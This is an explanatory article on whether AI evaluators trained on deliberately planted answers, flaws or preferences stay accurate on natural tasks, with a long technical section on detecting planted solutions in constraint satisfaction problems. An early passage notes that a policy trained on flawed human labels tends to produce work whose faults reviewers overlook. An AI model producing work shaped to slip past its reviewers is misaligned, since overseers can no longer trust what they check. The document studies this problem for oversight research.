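# Whether evaluators trained on planted ground truth transfer to naturally arising tasks

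## What planted ground truth is and why evaluators are trained on it

An evaluator is an AI model that judges outputs, usually those of another AI model. Developers use evaluators to check a system's work before people rely on it and to train the system. In reinforcement learning, the evaluator's verdicts serve as rewards, and training makes outputs that earn high rewards more likely. The model being judged is called the policy. To build an evaluator, developers need examples labelled with the correct verdict, which are hard to get for much of the work that language models now do. Developers often get around this by choosing the verdict first and constructing an example to fit it. An evaluator trained this way may not stay accurate on examples that nobody constructed.

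Evaluators differ in what they return. A reward model scores an output, and its developers usually train it on pairs of outputs in which someone has marked one as better. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) contrasts traditional reward models, which return only a number, with generative reward models, which return a verdict along with a written critique or a chain of reasoning. A verifier classifies a solution, or a single step, as correct or incorrect. A critic writes comments that point out flaws, a monitor scans a model's behaviour for signs of harm, and a value learner infers what a person wants from choices, demonstrations or feedback. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes training on preferences as a way of moving human judgements into a reusable evaluator, with people judging a limited set of outputs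 and the model then applying their criteria to far more than anyone could read.

In machine learning, ground truth is the correct label of an example. Planted ground truth is a correct answer, a flaw or a value that someone chooses first and then builds a task around, so the label is known from how the task was built. A natural task arises in real use or from a model's own work, and nobody fixed its correct label in advance. An evaluator transfers if it is roughly as accurate on natural tasks as on planted ones.

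### Why correct labels are scarce

One difficulty is that accurate labels for errors in long reasoning are "expensive and time-consuming" to produce, according to *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026). When OpenAI paid contractors to review ChatGPT's code for *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), the median review took about fifty minutes, even though the snippets were typically short and the reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python.

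Spending more money does not help when no expert can judge the work reliably. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), describes "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which lack clear evaluation criteria and which people misjudge in systematic ways. Its examples come from safety research, such as deciding how much an experiment on a weaker model reveals about a stronger one. People can still label such tasks, but the labels contain their errors, and a policy trained on them tends to produce work whose faults reviewers overlook. Research on scalable oversight tries to address this problem, which AISI's research agenda *Computational Complexity Theory* defines as rewarding intended behaviour correctly even when humans cannot efficiently judge it. Developers therefore most need evaluators for tasks that lack trustworthy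 labels.

Natural material can also be poor training data even when experts can judge it. McAleese and colleagues give several reasons for not simply training a critic on unmodified answers. Many answers contain no severe flaw, so a critic has little to find. People who compare critiques are swayed by style, and they struggle to confirm an obscure complaint or notice an important problem that a critique left out. A known bug gives them something definite to look for. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) makes a similar case for constructed data. In an audit of a live search service, every recorded run had passed the service's answer check, yet many of the answers rested on sources that were not independent of one another. A reward model trained on the outcome of that check would have learned to score those answers highly.

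Planted mistakes also help measure recall, the share of all actual mistakes that an evaluator finds. Nobody can compute recall for an ordinary document without a full list of its mistakes. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), a study of errors in published AI papers, the researchers measured recall by inserting 90 mistakes into copies of five of their own papers. They measured precision, the share of flagged mistakes that are real, by checking the flags one by one. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, also inserted errors into papers to measure how many each AI review system catches.

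Planting answers all of these complaints, but it makes transfer to natural tasks hard to measure. Bowkis and colleagues distinguish the true task, which a system is meant to perform, from a training proxy, a related task that is easier to train for. Planted tasks are training proxies in this sense. If nobody can evaluate performance on the true task, nobody can directly measure how well training on the proxy transfers to it. That measurement would require natural labels, and people use planted tasks because those labels are hard to get.

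### A planted solution, a planted flaw, a planted value

The clearest example of planted ground truth comes from constraint satisfaction problems (CSPs), where the task is to find values for a set of variables that satisfy every constraint. In the best-known version, the variables are true or false and each constraint is a clause such as "a or b or not c". *Concentration of the number of solutions of random planted CSPs* (2015) describes a procedure for planting a solution. The procedure first assigns true or false to each variable at random. It then takes every possible clause of a given length, discards those the assignment violates, and keeps each of the others with a fixed probability.

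If the chosen assignment is a = true, b = false, c = true, the clauses "a or b or c" and "not a or not b or c" can both be added to the formula. The clause "not a or b or not c" cannot, because the assignment makes all three of its parts false. Eight possible clauses use each of these variables once, and the recipe excludes only that one. The chosen assignment therefore satisfies the formula, however long it grows. *Certifiable Near-Optimality* (2026) uses a more general definition, in which a "planting distribution" governs how the constraints line up with the chosen assignment.

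The idea has uses beyond logic. *On the Complexity of Random Satisfiability Problems with Planted Solutions* (2013) mentions networks with planted communities, which researchers use to study clustering, and a proposed cryptographic function meant to be easy to compute and hard to invert. A more recent proposal, *synthetic scalable oversight*, applies the idea to research. It describes small trained agents that explore artificial networks of theorems. Each theorem is true or false from the start, but the agents do not have access to the truth values.

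A planted flaw is made by damaging work that is sound, or assumed to be sound. For example, someone might take a working function that adds up the first ten entries of a list and change the stopping condition so that the loop runs an eleventh time. The altered function is labeled "incorrect", and the location of the fault is recorded. McAleese and colleagues had contractors insert bugs into ChatGPT's answers and describe each one as though they had caught it in code review. The contractors were also asked to confirm that an existing critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts, which made the bugs subtler. Flaws can also be planted in prose. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers by changing or cutting text. One cut removed the sentence that explained how a paper's key measure was calculated.

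A planted value is a preference that an experimenter writes into a simulated person. In *CRED* (2026), which concerns learning preferences from comparisons, each of ten simulated users has a reward function with its own chosen weights. The learner has to recover the rewards, and the experimenters check how closely its estimates correlate with the true ones. *From Weights to Words* (2026) sets out how such a user makes choices. Each option, a film for instance, has a list of features φ, and the user has a list of weights w, most of them zero. The user chooses at random, with a bias towards the option that the weights favour. In the standard form of this model, known as Bradley–Terry–Luce, the probability of choosing option A over option B is

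1 / (1 + exp(−w·(φ(A) − φ(B)))).

If the user puts a weight of 2 on humour, and film A has one more unit of humour than film B but is otherwise the same, the user picks A about 88% of the time. The other 12% of choices are noise, and the learner has to estimate the weights despite them. The same work also includes experiments with human subjects, whose true weights are unknown, so the learner's estimates can't be checked against them.

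### Labels that resemble planted ones

Planted labels are easy to confuse with labels that people find later for natural tasks. McAleese and colleagues used both. Besides inserted bugs, they had a set of bugs that ChatGPT had produced unprompted and a human rater had already noticed. These natural bugs were labeled after the code was written, and only because someone spotted them. Such a set over-represents errors that people can catch, and McAleese and colleagues remark that these bugs are typically easier for humans to spot. Bowkis and colleagues suggest another way to get later labels, using completed research whose outcome became known only after a model's training data ends.

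Tasks with an automatic checker are not always planted. A checker is a means of testing a candidate answer, whatever the origin of the task. For example, a program can compare a mathematical answer with a key, run code against tests, or check a formal proof. Whether a task is planted depends on the order in which the label and the task were created. Some tasks are both planted and checkable, such as a planted formula, where anyone can test an assignment by substitution. But an everyday programming problem with a test suite has a checker and no planted answer, while a psychology paper with a deleted sentence has a planted flaw that no program can confirm. A checker also does not always establish the truth. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) points out that a program that matches strings may reject "0.5" when the key has "1/2", and that a proof checker certifies the formal statement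 without certifying that the statement expresses the intended problem.

Developers also take labels from other models, for instance by asking a strong language model which of two answers is better. Such a label is an opinion about a finished task, and the evaluator can learn its mistakes. When a model instead inserts a flaw, the label follows from the edit, provided the edit worked. A model asked to break an argument may only reword it harmlessly, so the edits need to be checked. For *FindTheFlaws*, human experts reviewed the flaws that models had introduced and sometimes rewrote them. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) describes a mechanical test that each proposed edit must pass before it counts. Litvak, who spot-checked the planted errors but did not verify all of them by hand, acknowledges that a few may not be errors.

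### Different inputs and different labels

Write x for what the evaluator receives and y for the correct label. Planted tasks follow a joint distribution P(x, y), natural tasks another one, Q(x, y), and each splits into two factors:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x) and Q(x, y) = Q(x) · Q(y | x).

Transfer can fail if either factor differs between planted and natural tasks. If P(x) and Q(x) diverge, the evaluator sees inputs unlike those it was trained on. If P(y | x) and Q(y | x) diverge, the same input may deserve a different label, so an evaluator that is perfect on planted tasks can be wrong on natural ones even when the inputs match exactly.

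Most of the concerns researchers raise about planting are about the inputs. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that inserted bugs are distributed quite differently from a language model's natural errors, and *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) compares inserted errors with on-policy errors, which the model makes itself. Litvak distinguishes between planted errors that are unlike real ones and planted errors that are realistic individually but occur in the wrong proportions. The proportions may be wrong because Litvak spread the errors evenly over categories, and nobody knows how common each category is in actual papers. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues add in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) that the datasets used to test methods for tasks beyond human capability tend to be tidier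 than real ones. Often the training set has equal numbers of true and false items, every question has a definite answer, and no feature stands out more than truth does.

Differences in labels get less attention, though they are not hard to find. A simulated user keeps choosing comedies because of the planted weights. A real person with the same record may have chosen out of habit or to please someone else, in which case the correct inference about what that person wants is different. Examples with nothing planted in them raise the same problem. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* assesses false alarms on a copy of each paper without inserted errors, which assumes that the paper had no errors to begin with. Litvak's base papers had faults of their own that nobody had assessed, and Litvak did not measure false alarms. For its model of debate, *synthetic scalable oversight* defines ground truth as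 whatever the judge would conclude after seeing every possible argument, which is not the truth if the judge has a stubborn bias.

For planted CSPs, the planted distribution and the null model (random instances with nothing planted) are both explicitly defined, so researchers can prove statements about how much they differ. *Frozen variables in random boolean constraint satisfaction problems* (2012) notes, for example, that planting favours formulas with many solutions, while *Quiet Planting in the Locked Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (2009) studies a way of planting that barely changes the instances.

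Even if planted inputs look like unplanted ones, it takes a separate argument to show that their labels carry over. In a CSP with enough clauses, a random formula from the null model almost certainly has no solution, whereas a planted formula always has one. If no practical test can tell the two apart, an evaluator asked whether a formula has a solution sees inputs that look the same but have opposite correct answers. Training it on planted formulas alone would teach it to answer "yes" every time.

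## How a planted solution gives itself away in constraint problems

3-SAT is a constraint problem over true-or-false variables in which every clause has three literals, each a variable or its negation. With n variables, there are C(n,3) ways to choose three and eight ways to place the negations, so there are 8·C(n,3) possible clauses. The null model draws m of these at random. The planted model first fixes a hidden assignment, then draws only from the 7·C(n,3) clauses that the assignment satisfies.

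The planting rule removes only clauses that contradict the hidden assignment, but this biases the whole formula towards that assignment. The bias is not visible in any single clause, because a random formula could contain the same clause.

### The four-sevenths bias

Of the eight possible clauses on any three variables, planting excludes only the one whose literals are all false under the hidden assignment. In the remaining seven, each position holds a true literal four times and a false one three times. A literal in a planted formula therefore agrees with the hidden assignment 4/7 of the time, or about 57%, compared with 50% by chance. For clauses of k literals the share is 2^(k−1)/(2^k − 1), which falls towards one half as clauses get longer.

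Jia, Moore and Strain wanted test problems for SAT solvers that were hard but sure to have a solution. In *Generating Hard Satisfiable Formulas by Hiding Solutions Deceptively* (2005), they report that planted formulas were too easy, because a variable that is true in the hidden assignment tends to appear more often plain than negated. A solver can therefore guess the variable's value by counting how often each form appears.

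Random 3-SAT has a threshold number of clauses per variable above which formulas almost certainly have no solution. Jia and colleagues put it at about 4.27, and *An upper bound of 4.268 for the random 3-SAT satisfiability threshold* (2026) gives an upper bound just below that. A formula with 1,000 variables and 4,200 clauses has 4.2 clauses per variable. Most random formulas at that density should still have solutions, so having one does not set a planted formula apart.

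The 4,200 clauses contain 12,600 literals, so each variable occurs about 12.6 times. On average, the occurrences that agree with the hidden value outnumber the others by 12.6 × (4/7 − 3/7) = 1.8. The number of occurrences roughly follows a Poisson distribution, so this lead has a standard deviation of √12.6, or about 3.55, which is about twice its mean. Under a normal approximation, the majority matches the hidden value with probability Φ(1.8/3.55) ≈ 0.69, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Voting therefore recovers about 690 of the 1,000 values, compared with 500 for coin flips. Recovering 99% by voting alone would take about 265 occurrences of each variable, or 88 clauses per variable.

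Solvers that use the bias as a starting direction can do much better than a vote alone. Jia and colleagues tested survey propagation, a method from statistical physics that passes messages between clauses and variables, on formulas with 10,000 variables. It solved random formulas up to 4.25 clauses per variable and planted ones up to 5.6. When they reweighted the clauses to cancel the bias, the limit for planted formulas fell back to 4.25, even though every formula still had a solution. So the bias, rather than the existence of a solution, had made the planted formulas easier.

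### Detection and recovery

Deciding whether a formula came from the planted model or the null model (detection) takes far less evidence than finding the hidden values (recovery), because weak evidence from all the variables can be added together.

One way to detect planting is to square the difference between each variable's plain and negated occurrences, then add up the squares over all 1,000 variables in the example. Squaring removes the direction of each imbalance, so this doesn't require knowing the hidden values. In a random formula the total averages 12,600, with a standard deviation of about 563. In a planted formula it averages about 15,840, which is 5.7 standard deviations higher. A cut-off halfway between the two averages would misclassify fewer than one in a hundred formulas of either kind. Voting gets three in ten of the hidden values wrong on the same planted formulas.

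The sum of squares works because it counts pairs. In a random formula, two occurrences of the same variable in different clauses have the same sign, both plain or both negated, half the time. In a planted formula, they have the same sign if both agree with the hidden value or both disagree with it, which happens with probability (4/7)² + (3/7)² = 25/49, or about 51%. The difference is only about one percentage point, but the example contains roughly 79,400 such pairs, so planting adds about 810 matching pairs. Chance alone moves the count by about 141.

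The two models differ by about 3m/(49·√(2n)) standard deviations, so detection depends on how m compares with the square root of n. A formula with a million variables and 120,000 clauses would be 5.2 standard deviations from the null average. But about 70% of its variables would not appear in any clause, so no method could recover their values.

Berthet (2014), in *Optimal Testing for Planted Satisfiability Problems*, proved that √n is the best possible rate. The proof uses the likelihood ratio, the probability of a formula under the planted model divided by its probability under the null model. This ratio equals Z/E[Z], where Z is the number of assignments that satisfy the formula and E[Z] = 2^n·(1 − 2^(−k))^m is the average of Z over random formulas. If no variable occurs in two clauses, each clause rules out exactly one of the 2^k settings of its own k variables, so Z equals E[Z] and the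 formula gives no evidence for either model. With far fewer than √n clauses, variables are unlikely to repeat, so every test does little better than guessing. Once the number of clauses, m, exceeds a large enough multiple of √n, the likelihood ratio separates the models.

Computing Z means counting solutions, which is intractable in general, so Berthet gives a quick test that also succeeds at √n. The test uses only variables that appear more than once as the first literal of a clause, and checks whether their first two such appearances have the same sign. For k = 3, the match rate that indicates a planted solution is the 25/49 from the pair calculation.

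Berthet also considers producing satisfiable formulas by drawing random ones and keeping those that have a solution. Detecting this filtering takes a number of clauses proportional to n, because below the satisfiability threshold nearly every random formula has a solution, so filtering discards almost nothing. Uniform planting also produces only satisfiable formulas but leaves evidence at √n clauses, so that early evidence comes from how it chooses clauses. Filtering is not a practical replacement at scale because, as Jia and colleagues point out, large random formulas near the threshold are too hard to sort into solvable and unsolvable.

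A test that detects planting is also a poor test of whether a formula has a solution. In 2002 Uriel Feige hypothesised that no efficient algorithm can refute most random 3-SAT formulas with a fixed number of clauses per variable while never refuting a satisfiable one. Berthet's quick test does not contradict this, because it may err in both directions. For example, it can classify a satisfiable formula as random if the formula lacks the usual bias. Strong refutation means certifying that no assignment does much better than a random guess. *Strong Refutation for Random Quantum 3-SAT at Constant Density* (Chan and Xu, 2026) reports that the known efficient algorithms for strongly refuting random 3-SAT need about √n clauses per variable, or n^(3/2) in total. At that density, the bias in a planted formula's signs is far more than enough to detect it.

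### Distribution complexity

Uniform planting is one of many ways to build clauses around a hidden assignment. *On the Complexity of Random Satisfiability Problems with Planted Solutions* treats these methods together. Each literal is labeled +1 if it is true under the hidden assignment and −1 if it is false, so a clause of k literals has a pattern y of k values. A probability distribution Q over these patterns defines the generator, which draws each clause with probability proportional to Q(y).

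To see what Q gives away, choose a set S of positions in the clause and multiply the values found there. The Fourier coefficient of Q on S is the average of that product, scaled by a constant:

Q̂(S) = (1/2^k) · Σ_y Q(y) · Π_{i∈S} y_i.

The coefficient is nonzero when the product of the literals' values at those positions is biased toward one value. The distribution complexity r is the size of the smallest non-empty set S for which Q̂(S) ≠ 0. Anyone who examines fewer than r positions at a time sees every pattern of values equally often, as in a random formula.

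In uniform planted 3-SAT, the planted solution makes each literal in a clause true with probability 4/7 and false with probability 3/7. Counting true as +1 and false as −1, the average value of a literal is 4/7 − 3/7 = 1/7. Because this average isn't zero, one position is enough, so r = 1. Longer clauses also have r = 1.

In not-all-equal SAT, a clause must contain at least one true and one false literal. A three-literal clause therefore allows six patterns, and each literal is true in three of them, so counting signs gives no information about the hidden solution. But any two of the literals have equal values in two patterns and opposite values in four, so their product averages −1/3 and r = 2. Jia and colleagues describe how the local search solver WalkSAT uses such correlations. After it has set a few variables in line with a hidden solution, neighbouring variables also start to be pushed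 consistently toward one value, and it solves these formulas in polynomial time.

Noisy parity, also called noisy k-XOR, hides the planted assignment as well as any k-literal clause can. Each constraint requires an odd number of its k literals to be true, and the planted assignment violates a fixed share of the constraints. The values of any k − 1 literals are uniformly random, because the last one can make the total odd or even. Only the product of all k values has a non-zero average, so r = k.

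*Subsampled Power Iteration* (Feldman, Perkins and Vempala, 2014) gives a single algorithm for all these cases. The algorithm first keeps only r literals of each clause, at positions where the number of true literals is biased toward even or odd. This turns any planting distribution into noisy parity on r literals. It then builds a network that links the first literal of each shortened clause to the group formed by the other r − 1. True literals link somewhat more often to groups of one parity, and false literals to groups of the other. The algorithm gives each literal a random starting score and passes the scores back and forth across the links, using a fresh random portion of the links each time. The scores gradually align with the hidden assignment or its mirror image, and a vote over the later rounds determines each value.

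This procedure needs on the order of n^(r/2)·log n clauses for r ≥ 2, and its running time grows in proportion to the number of clauses. For r = 1, a majority vote is enough. With about √n clauses, it gets on the order of √n more variables right than guessing would, and with about n·log n it recovers the whole planted assignment.

| Planting distribution | Literals that jointly lean | Average of their product | r | Clauses for efficient full recovery, up to constants |
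|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform k-SAT | one | 1/(2^k − 1) | 1 | n·log n |
| Not-all-equal k-SAT, k ≥ 3 | two | −1/(2^(k−1) − 1) | 2 | n·log n |
| Noisy parity with bias ρ | all k | ρ or −ρ | k | n^(k/2)·log n, for k ≥ 2 |

The exponent r/2 has the same source as the √n in Berthet's result. There are about n^r ways to choose r variables, and by the birthday paradox a random sample starts to contain repeats when its size reaches about the square root of that number, n^(r/2). Mao (2026), in *Near Optimal Algorithms for Noisy k-XOR under Low-Degree Heuristic*, explains that at around n^(k/2) constraints, overlaps become common enough for an algorithm to combine noisy observations into a stronger signal.

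Babakhani, Fontana and colleagues (2026), in *Hypergraph cycle enumeration for efficient inference of planted k-XOR with smooth trade-off*, use a more general kind of overlap called an even cover, a set of constraints in which every variable occurs an even number of times. Multiplying the reported parities cancels the hidden values and leaves only the noise. With l constraints in the cover, the product averages ρ^l in a planted instance and zero in a random one. In the 3-SAT example, multiplying the signs of a variable's two occurrences cancels its hidden value in the same way.

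### How firm the barrier is

When r is three or more, a formula can determine its hidden assignment with far fewer constraints than any known efficient algorithm needs to find it. For noisy parity with 1,000 variables and k = 4, n·log n is about 7,000 and n^(k/2) is a million. Ignoring constant factors, a formula with between 7,000 and a million constraints determines its hidden assignment, but no known polynomial-time algorithm finds it.

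*On the Complexity of Random Satisfiability Problems with Planted Solutions* proves that a large class of methods, called statistical algorithms, cannot close the gap. A statistical algorithm submits a function of a single clause to an oracle and gets back an estimate of the function's average, without seeing the clauses themselves. The oracle in the main theorem, VSTAT(t), is roughly as accurate as an average over t random clauses, and can return any answer within that margin. To tell planted instances from random ones with probability at least 2/3 using polynomially many queries, a statistical algorithm needs t to be n^r, up to logarithmic factors. The bound doesn't depend on any unproved assumption such as P ≠ NP. Spectral methods, gradient descent, Markov chain sampling and most standard convex optimisation all have statistical versions, so the bound covers much of what people would try.

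The n^r in this theorem is the square of the n^(r/2) that the actual algorithm uses, because the theorem's oracle returns too little information per query. A second oracle draws one fresh clause and reports which of L categories it falls into. For this oracle, the number of calls times L must be at least about (n/log n)^r. With L = n^(r/2), that means about n^(r/2) calls, and the power-iteration algorithm comes close to this. If L is large enough to identify the clause completely, the oracle amounts to ordinary access to the data and the bound is no longer useful. The match at n^(r/2) therefore holds for algorithms that learn a limited amount from each clause.

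Gaussian elimination falls outside the class. Without noise, each parity constraint is a linear equation modulo 2, and elimination solves the system once there are about n equations, however large k is. Noise makes elimination fail because it repeatedly adds equations together, and the sum of l noisy equations has bias ρ^l. If 5% of the equations are wrong, then ρ = 0.9, and adding 50 of them shrinks the bias to about 0.005.

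The same work conjectures that every polynomial-time algorithm needs at least n^(r/2) clauses, up to logarithmic factors, when a constant fraction of the clauses are random. The random clauses are meant to rule out elimination. An earlier version of the conjecture excluded only distributions with a simple algebraic form, and Applebaum and Lovett disproved it with an algorithm that fixed some variables and then used elimination on the rest.

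Recent work supports the revised conjecture without proving it. In *The Kikuchi Hierarchy is Sharp for kXOR*, Schmidhuber and Hastings (2026) show that tests built from products of a limited number of constraint labels fail below the conjectured curve, but they note that this does not bound the running time of arbitrary algorithms. Mao proves a similar result and notes that in some other noisy models, problems on which all such tests fail have turned out to be easy. Mao also describes an algorithm for very low noise that does better than such tests would suggest. For k = 5 and an error rate of n^(−0.7), it needs about n^1.8 constraints, well under n^2.5, although its running time is slightly more than polynomial. This is not a counterexample, because the conjecture assumes a constant error rate.

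Well-established hardness conjectures can fail, too. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal AI system had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that 3-SAT takes exponential time in the worst case. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the result has a public formalization in the Lean proof language and does not show that P equals NP. The n^(r/2) conjecture still stands because it is a separate claim about polynomial-time algorithms on random instances. But a generator is less secure if the safety of its planting depends on that conjecture rather than on a proof.

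Even if the conjecture is true, it limits only polynomial-time algorithms. Basu, Hsieh and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Random Planted CSPs below the n^{k/2} Threshold*, give an algorithm that trades running time for clauses. It takes a parameter ℓ, runs in time n^(O(ℓ)), and for r ≥ 2 and fixed k succeeds with about

n·log n · (n/ℓ)^(r/2 − 1)

clauses. Keeping ℓ constant gives the polynomial-time figure again, up to a logarithmic factor. For r = 4, multiplying ℓ by ten cuts the clauses needed to a tenth, but it also multiplies the exponent in the bound on running time by ten. The algorithm first finds an assignment close to the planted one by solving a relaxed version of the problem, then corrects the remaining errors. Mao and, separately, Schmidhuber and Hastings have since removed the logarithmic loss for noisy parity.

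Even small problems require a lot of computation. Babakhani and colleagues ran a standard method of this type on noisy parity with only 50 variables and k = 4. At the sixth level of the trade-off, it took about five and a half hours per instance, while their own method took about five minutes. Whether someone can detect a planted solution therefore depends on r, the number of clauses and the available computation.

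### Correct labels on marked formulas

Every formula that uniform planting produces has a solution, so an audit of the labels would find no mistakes. The planted solution does affect the proportions of different kinds of clauses, but a reader could detect this only by comparing many clauses with what another source would produce, not by inspecting them one at a time.

Planting can also be detected in small instances if there are enough of them. A planted formula with 50 variables and 210 clauses differs from a random one by only about 1.3 standard deviations, too little to tell reliably whether that formula was planted. But planting produces a surplus of matching signs whatever the hidden assignment is, so the evidence accumulates across formulas. Twenty such formulas together provide about as much evidence as the 1,000-variable example, and a training set may contain thousands.

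Suppose a developer trains a classifier to tell solvable formulas from unsolvable ones, using planted formulas as the solvable examples and random formulas from well above the satisfiability threshold as the unsolvable ones. The classifier could score almost perfectly by counting matching signs, without learning anything about solutions. Most ordinary random formulas at 4.2 clauses per variable have solutions, but they lack a surplus of matching signs, so the classifier would label nearly all of them unsolvable. Training it on more planted examples, even with correct labels, would reinforce the mistake.

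## Planting that cannot be detected, and what that guarantees

Uniform planting is easy to detect because literals agree with the hidden assignment more often than they disagree. Researchers have removed that bias from 3-SAT either by hiding a second solution that cancels it or by changing how often each kind of clause appears.

### Two repairs of planted 3-SAT

In *Hiding Satisfying Assignments*, Achlioptas, Jia and Moore hid a random assignment together with its complement, which gives every variable the opposite value. Their generator rejects any clause that either assignment violates. This produces planted not-all-equal formulas, which have no bias in single literals and a distribution complexity of 2.

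Jia and colleagues kept a single hidden assignment and gave each clause with t true literals a weight of q^t, where q is at most 1. Uniform planting is the case q = 1, and a smaller q makes clauses with several true literals rarer. On any three variables, three sign patterns have one true literal, three have two, and one has three. Subtracting false literals from true ones in each pattern and adding up the weighted results gives

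−3q + 3q² + 3q³ = 3q(q² + q − 1).

The sum is zero when q² + q = 1, so the balanced value is q* = (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618. At q*, about 57% of clauses have one true literal, 35% have two and 7% have three, an average of 1.5 per clause. Below q* the sum is negative, and literals disagree with the hidden assignment more often than they agree with it. They agree 47% of the time at q = 0.5 and 42% at q = 0.3. Jia and colleagues call formulas with q below q* deceptive.

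They explain the effect on solvers by calculating the expected number of solutions at each level of agreement with the hidden assignment. A random starting assignment agrees with the hidden one on about half the variables. Under uniform planting, the expected number of solutions increases as agreement rises above half, which pushes a local search toward the hidden assignment. Under balanced planting, that number has no slope at the halfway point, and in deceptive formulas the slope leads the search away from the hidden assignment.

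Their experiments fit this account. At 5.5 clauses per variable, where random formulas almost never have solutions, zChaff, a complete solver (one that can also prove that no solution exists), took about as long on balanced and two-solution formulas as on random ones. It took much less time on uniformly planted formulas and somewhat more on deceptive ones. At the same density, WalkSAT's running time grew polynomially with the number of variables on uniform and two-solution formulas, but exponentially on balanced ones and faster still on deceptive ones. Survey propagation solved balanced formulas only up to 4.25 clauses per variable, the same as for random formulas, but solved two-solution formulas up to about 4.8.

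Deceptive formulas are easy to solve at low densities because they also have solutions far from the hidden one, and a solver led away from the hidden solution finds those instead. These other solutions disappear as the density rises. For q = 0.5, Jia and colleagues calculate that none remain above 5.6 clauses per variable.

A bias only helps a solver that uses it. In denser formulas, with 20 to 60 clauses per variable, Achlioptas and colleagues found that zChaff made 100 to 100,000 times fewer branching decisions on uniformly planted formulas than on random ones. All the kinds of formula were about equally hard for Satz, another complete solver, which always tries "false" first when it sets a variable and so ignores which value the clauses favour.

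For the same reason, a formula that defeats these solvers may still be easy to recognise as planted. Deceptive formulas have distribution complexity 1. The sum-of-squares test is unaffected by the direction of a bias, so it can detect them, and taking the opposite of the majority vote would recover hidden values. Balanced formulas have no bias in single literals, but two literals in the same clause have opposite values more often than chance. Their product averages −0.236, so the distribution complexity is 2, and subsampled power iteration can recover the whole assignment from about n·log n clauses.

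Finding a solution can be a test for planting. Random formulas with 5.5 clauses per variable almost never have a solution, so solving a two-solution formula at that density with WalkSAT is enough to show that it was planted.

### Quiet planting in graph colouring

A colouring of a graph gives each vertex one of a fixed number of colours so that no edge joins two vertices of the same colour. Krzakala and Zdeborová (2009), in *Hiding Quiet Solutions in Random Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, planted a colouring by colouring the vertices at random and then adding random edges between vertices of different colours. Every vertex has the same expected number of neighbours, spread evenly over the other colours, so nothing about an individual vertex reveals its colour. Uniform planting in 3-SAT lacks this property.

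The cavity method, a non-rigorous technique from statistical physics, predicts how planted graphs, which are built around a hidden colouring, change as the average number of edges per vertex increases. When the graphs are sparse, almost all colourings belong to one large cluster. With more edges, the colourings split into exponentially many clusters, and the hidden colouring lies in one that looks like the rest. Up to the condensation threshold, planted and random graphs should be equivalent in the limit of large graphs. Beyond it, the hidden colouring's cluster contains more colourings than all the others combined. Beyond the colourability threshold, where random graphs have no colouring, it is the only cluster left in planted graphs.

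Even then, the hidden colouring can be very hard to find. Krzakala and Zdeborová predict that finding it becomes easy only when the average degree exceeds (number of colours − 1)², which is 16 for five colours. Above that level, belief propagation, an algorithm that passes probabilities between neighbouring vertices, finds the hidden colouring by itself. Between the colourability threshold and 16, none of the solvers they tried found a colouring in polynomial time. At lower degrees, a local search called Walk-COL performed the same on planted and random graphs with 100,000 vertices.

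### Contiguity and the condensation threshold

Coja-Oghlan, Kapetanopoulos and Müller (2018), in *The Replica Symmetric Phase of Random Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, proved much of this picture for a broad class of problems. Their central notion is contiguity. Two distributions are mutually contiguous if, as the instances grow, the same events have probability tending to zero under both.

They proved that the planted and null models are mutually contiguous at every density below the condensation threshold, so no test, however long it runs, can almost always identify which model an instance came from. Above the threshold, such a test exists if the problem meets one further technical condition, as colouring and not-all-equal SAT do. The test from their proof takes exponential time.

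The threshold can be far below the point where planting becomes easy to detect. For ten colours, the leading terms of their formulas give an average degree of about 42 for condensation and about 43 for the end of colourability, while belief propagation should need a degree above 81 to detect the planting. Between 43 and 81, planted graphs have a colouring and random graphs do not, but no known efficient algorithm can distinguish them.

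The proof depends on the number of solutions, Z. Planting makes an instance more likely in proportion to how many solutions it has, so the planted model is the null model reweighted by Z/E[Z], the same likelihood ratio that Berthet used for 3-SAT. Coja-Oghlan and colleagues show that, below the condensation threshold, Z stays within a bounded factor of its average once the number of constraints is fixed. An event that is vanishingly rare under one model is therefore also vanishingly rare under the other.

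Planting can still change the probability of events that are not rare. For example, with three colours and an average degree of 3, which is below the condensation threshold, a large random graph has 4.5 triangles on average. In a planted graph, the three corners of a triangle must all have different colours, which lowers the average to 3.375. If both kinds of graph are equally common, someone who guesses "planted" whenever a graph has three triangles or fewer will be right about 61% of the time. This accuracy does not improve with larger graphs, because the average number of triangles stays the same.

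Having more graphs makes it easier to tell planted ones from random ones. A hundred random graphs contain about 450 triangles in total and a hundred planted ones about 338, a gap of more than five standard deviations. Contiguity applies to one large instance, or to a fixed number of them, so evidence can still accumulate across a training set.

### Where 3-SAT stands

The theorem does not cover ordinary k-SAT. It requires that no constraint favour a particular value for a variable when the other variables are random, but a clause always favours the value that makes its literal true. As a result, the number of solutions varies by factors of around e^√n between random formulas of the same size. Reweighting by such factors moves most of the probability onto formulas that are very rare in the null model.

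Both repaired versions of 3-SAT meet the conditions for contiguity, but only at fairly low densities. Coja-Oghlan and colleagues give a general upper limit on the condensation threshold, called the Kesten–Stigum bound. For these two versions it comes to

1 / (k(k − 1)ρ²) clauses per variable,

where ρ is the average product of two literals' values in the same clause. With k = 3, two-solution planting has ρ = −1/3 and a limit of 1.5 clauses per variable. Balanced planting has ρ = −0.236 and a limit of about 2.99. Jia and colleagues ran their solvers at densities of 4 and above, where the theorem no longer guarantees contiguity for either version. For two-solution planting it guarantees the opposite, that some test is almost always right.

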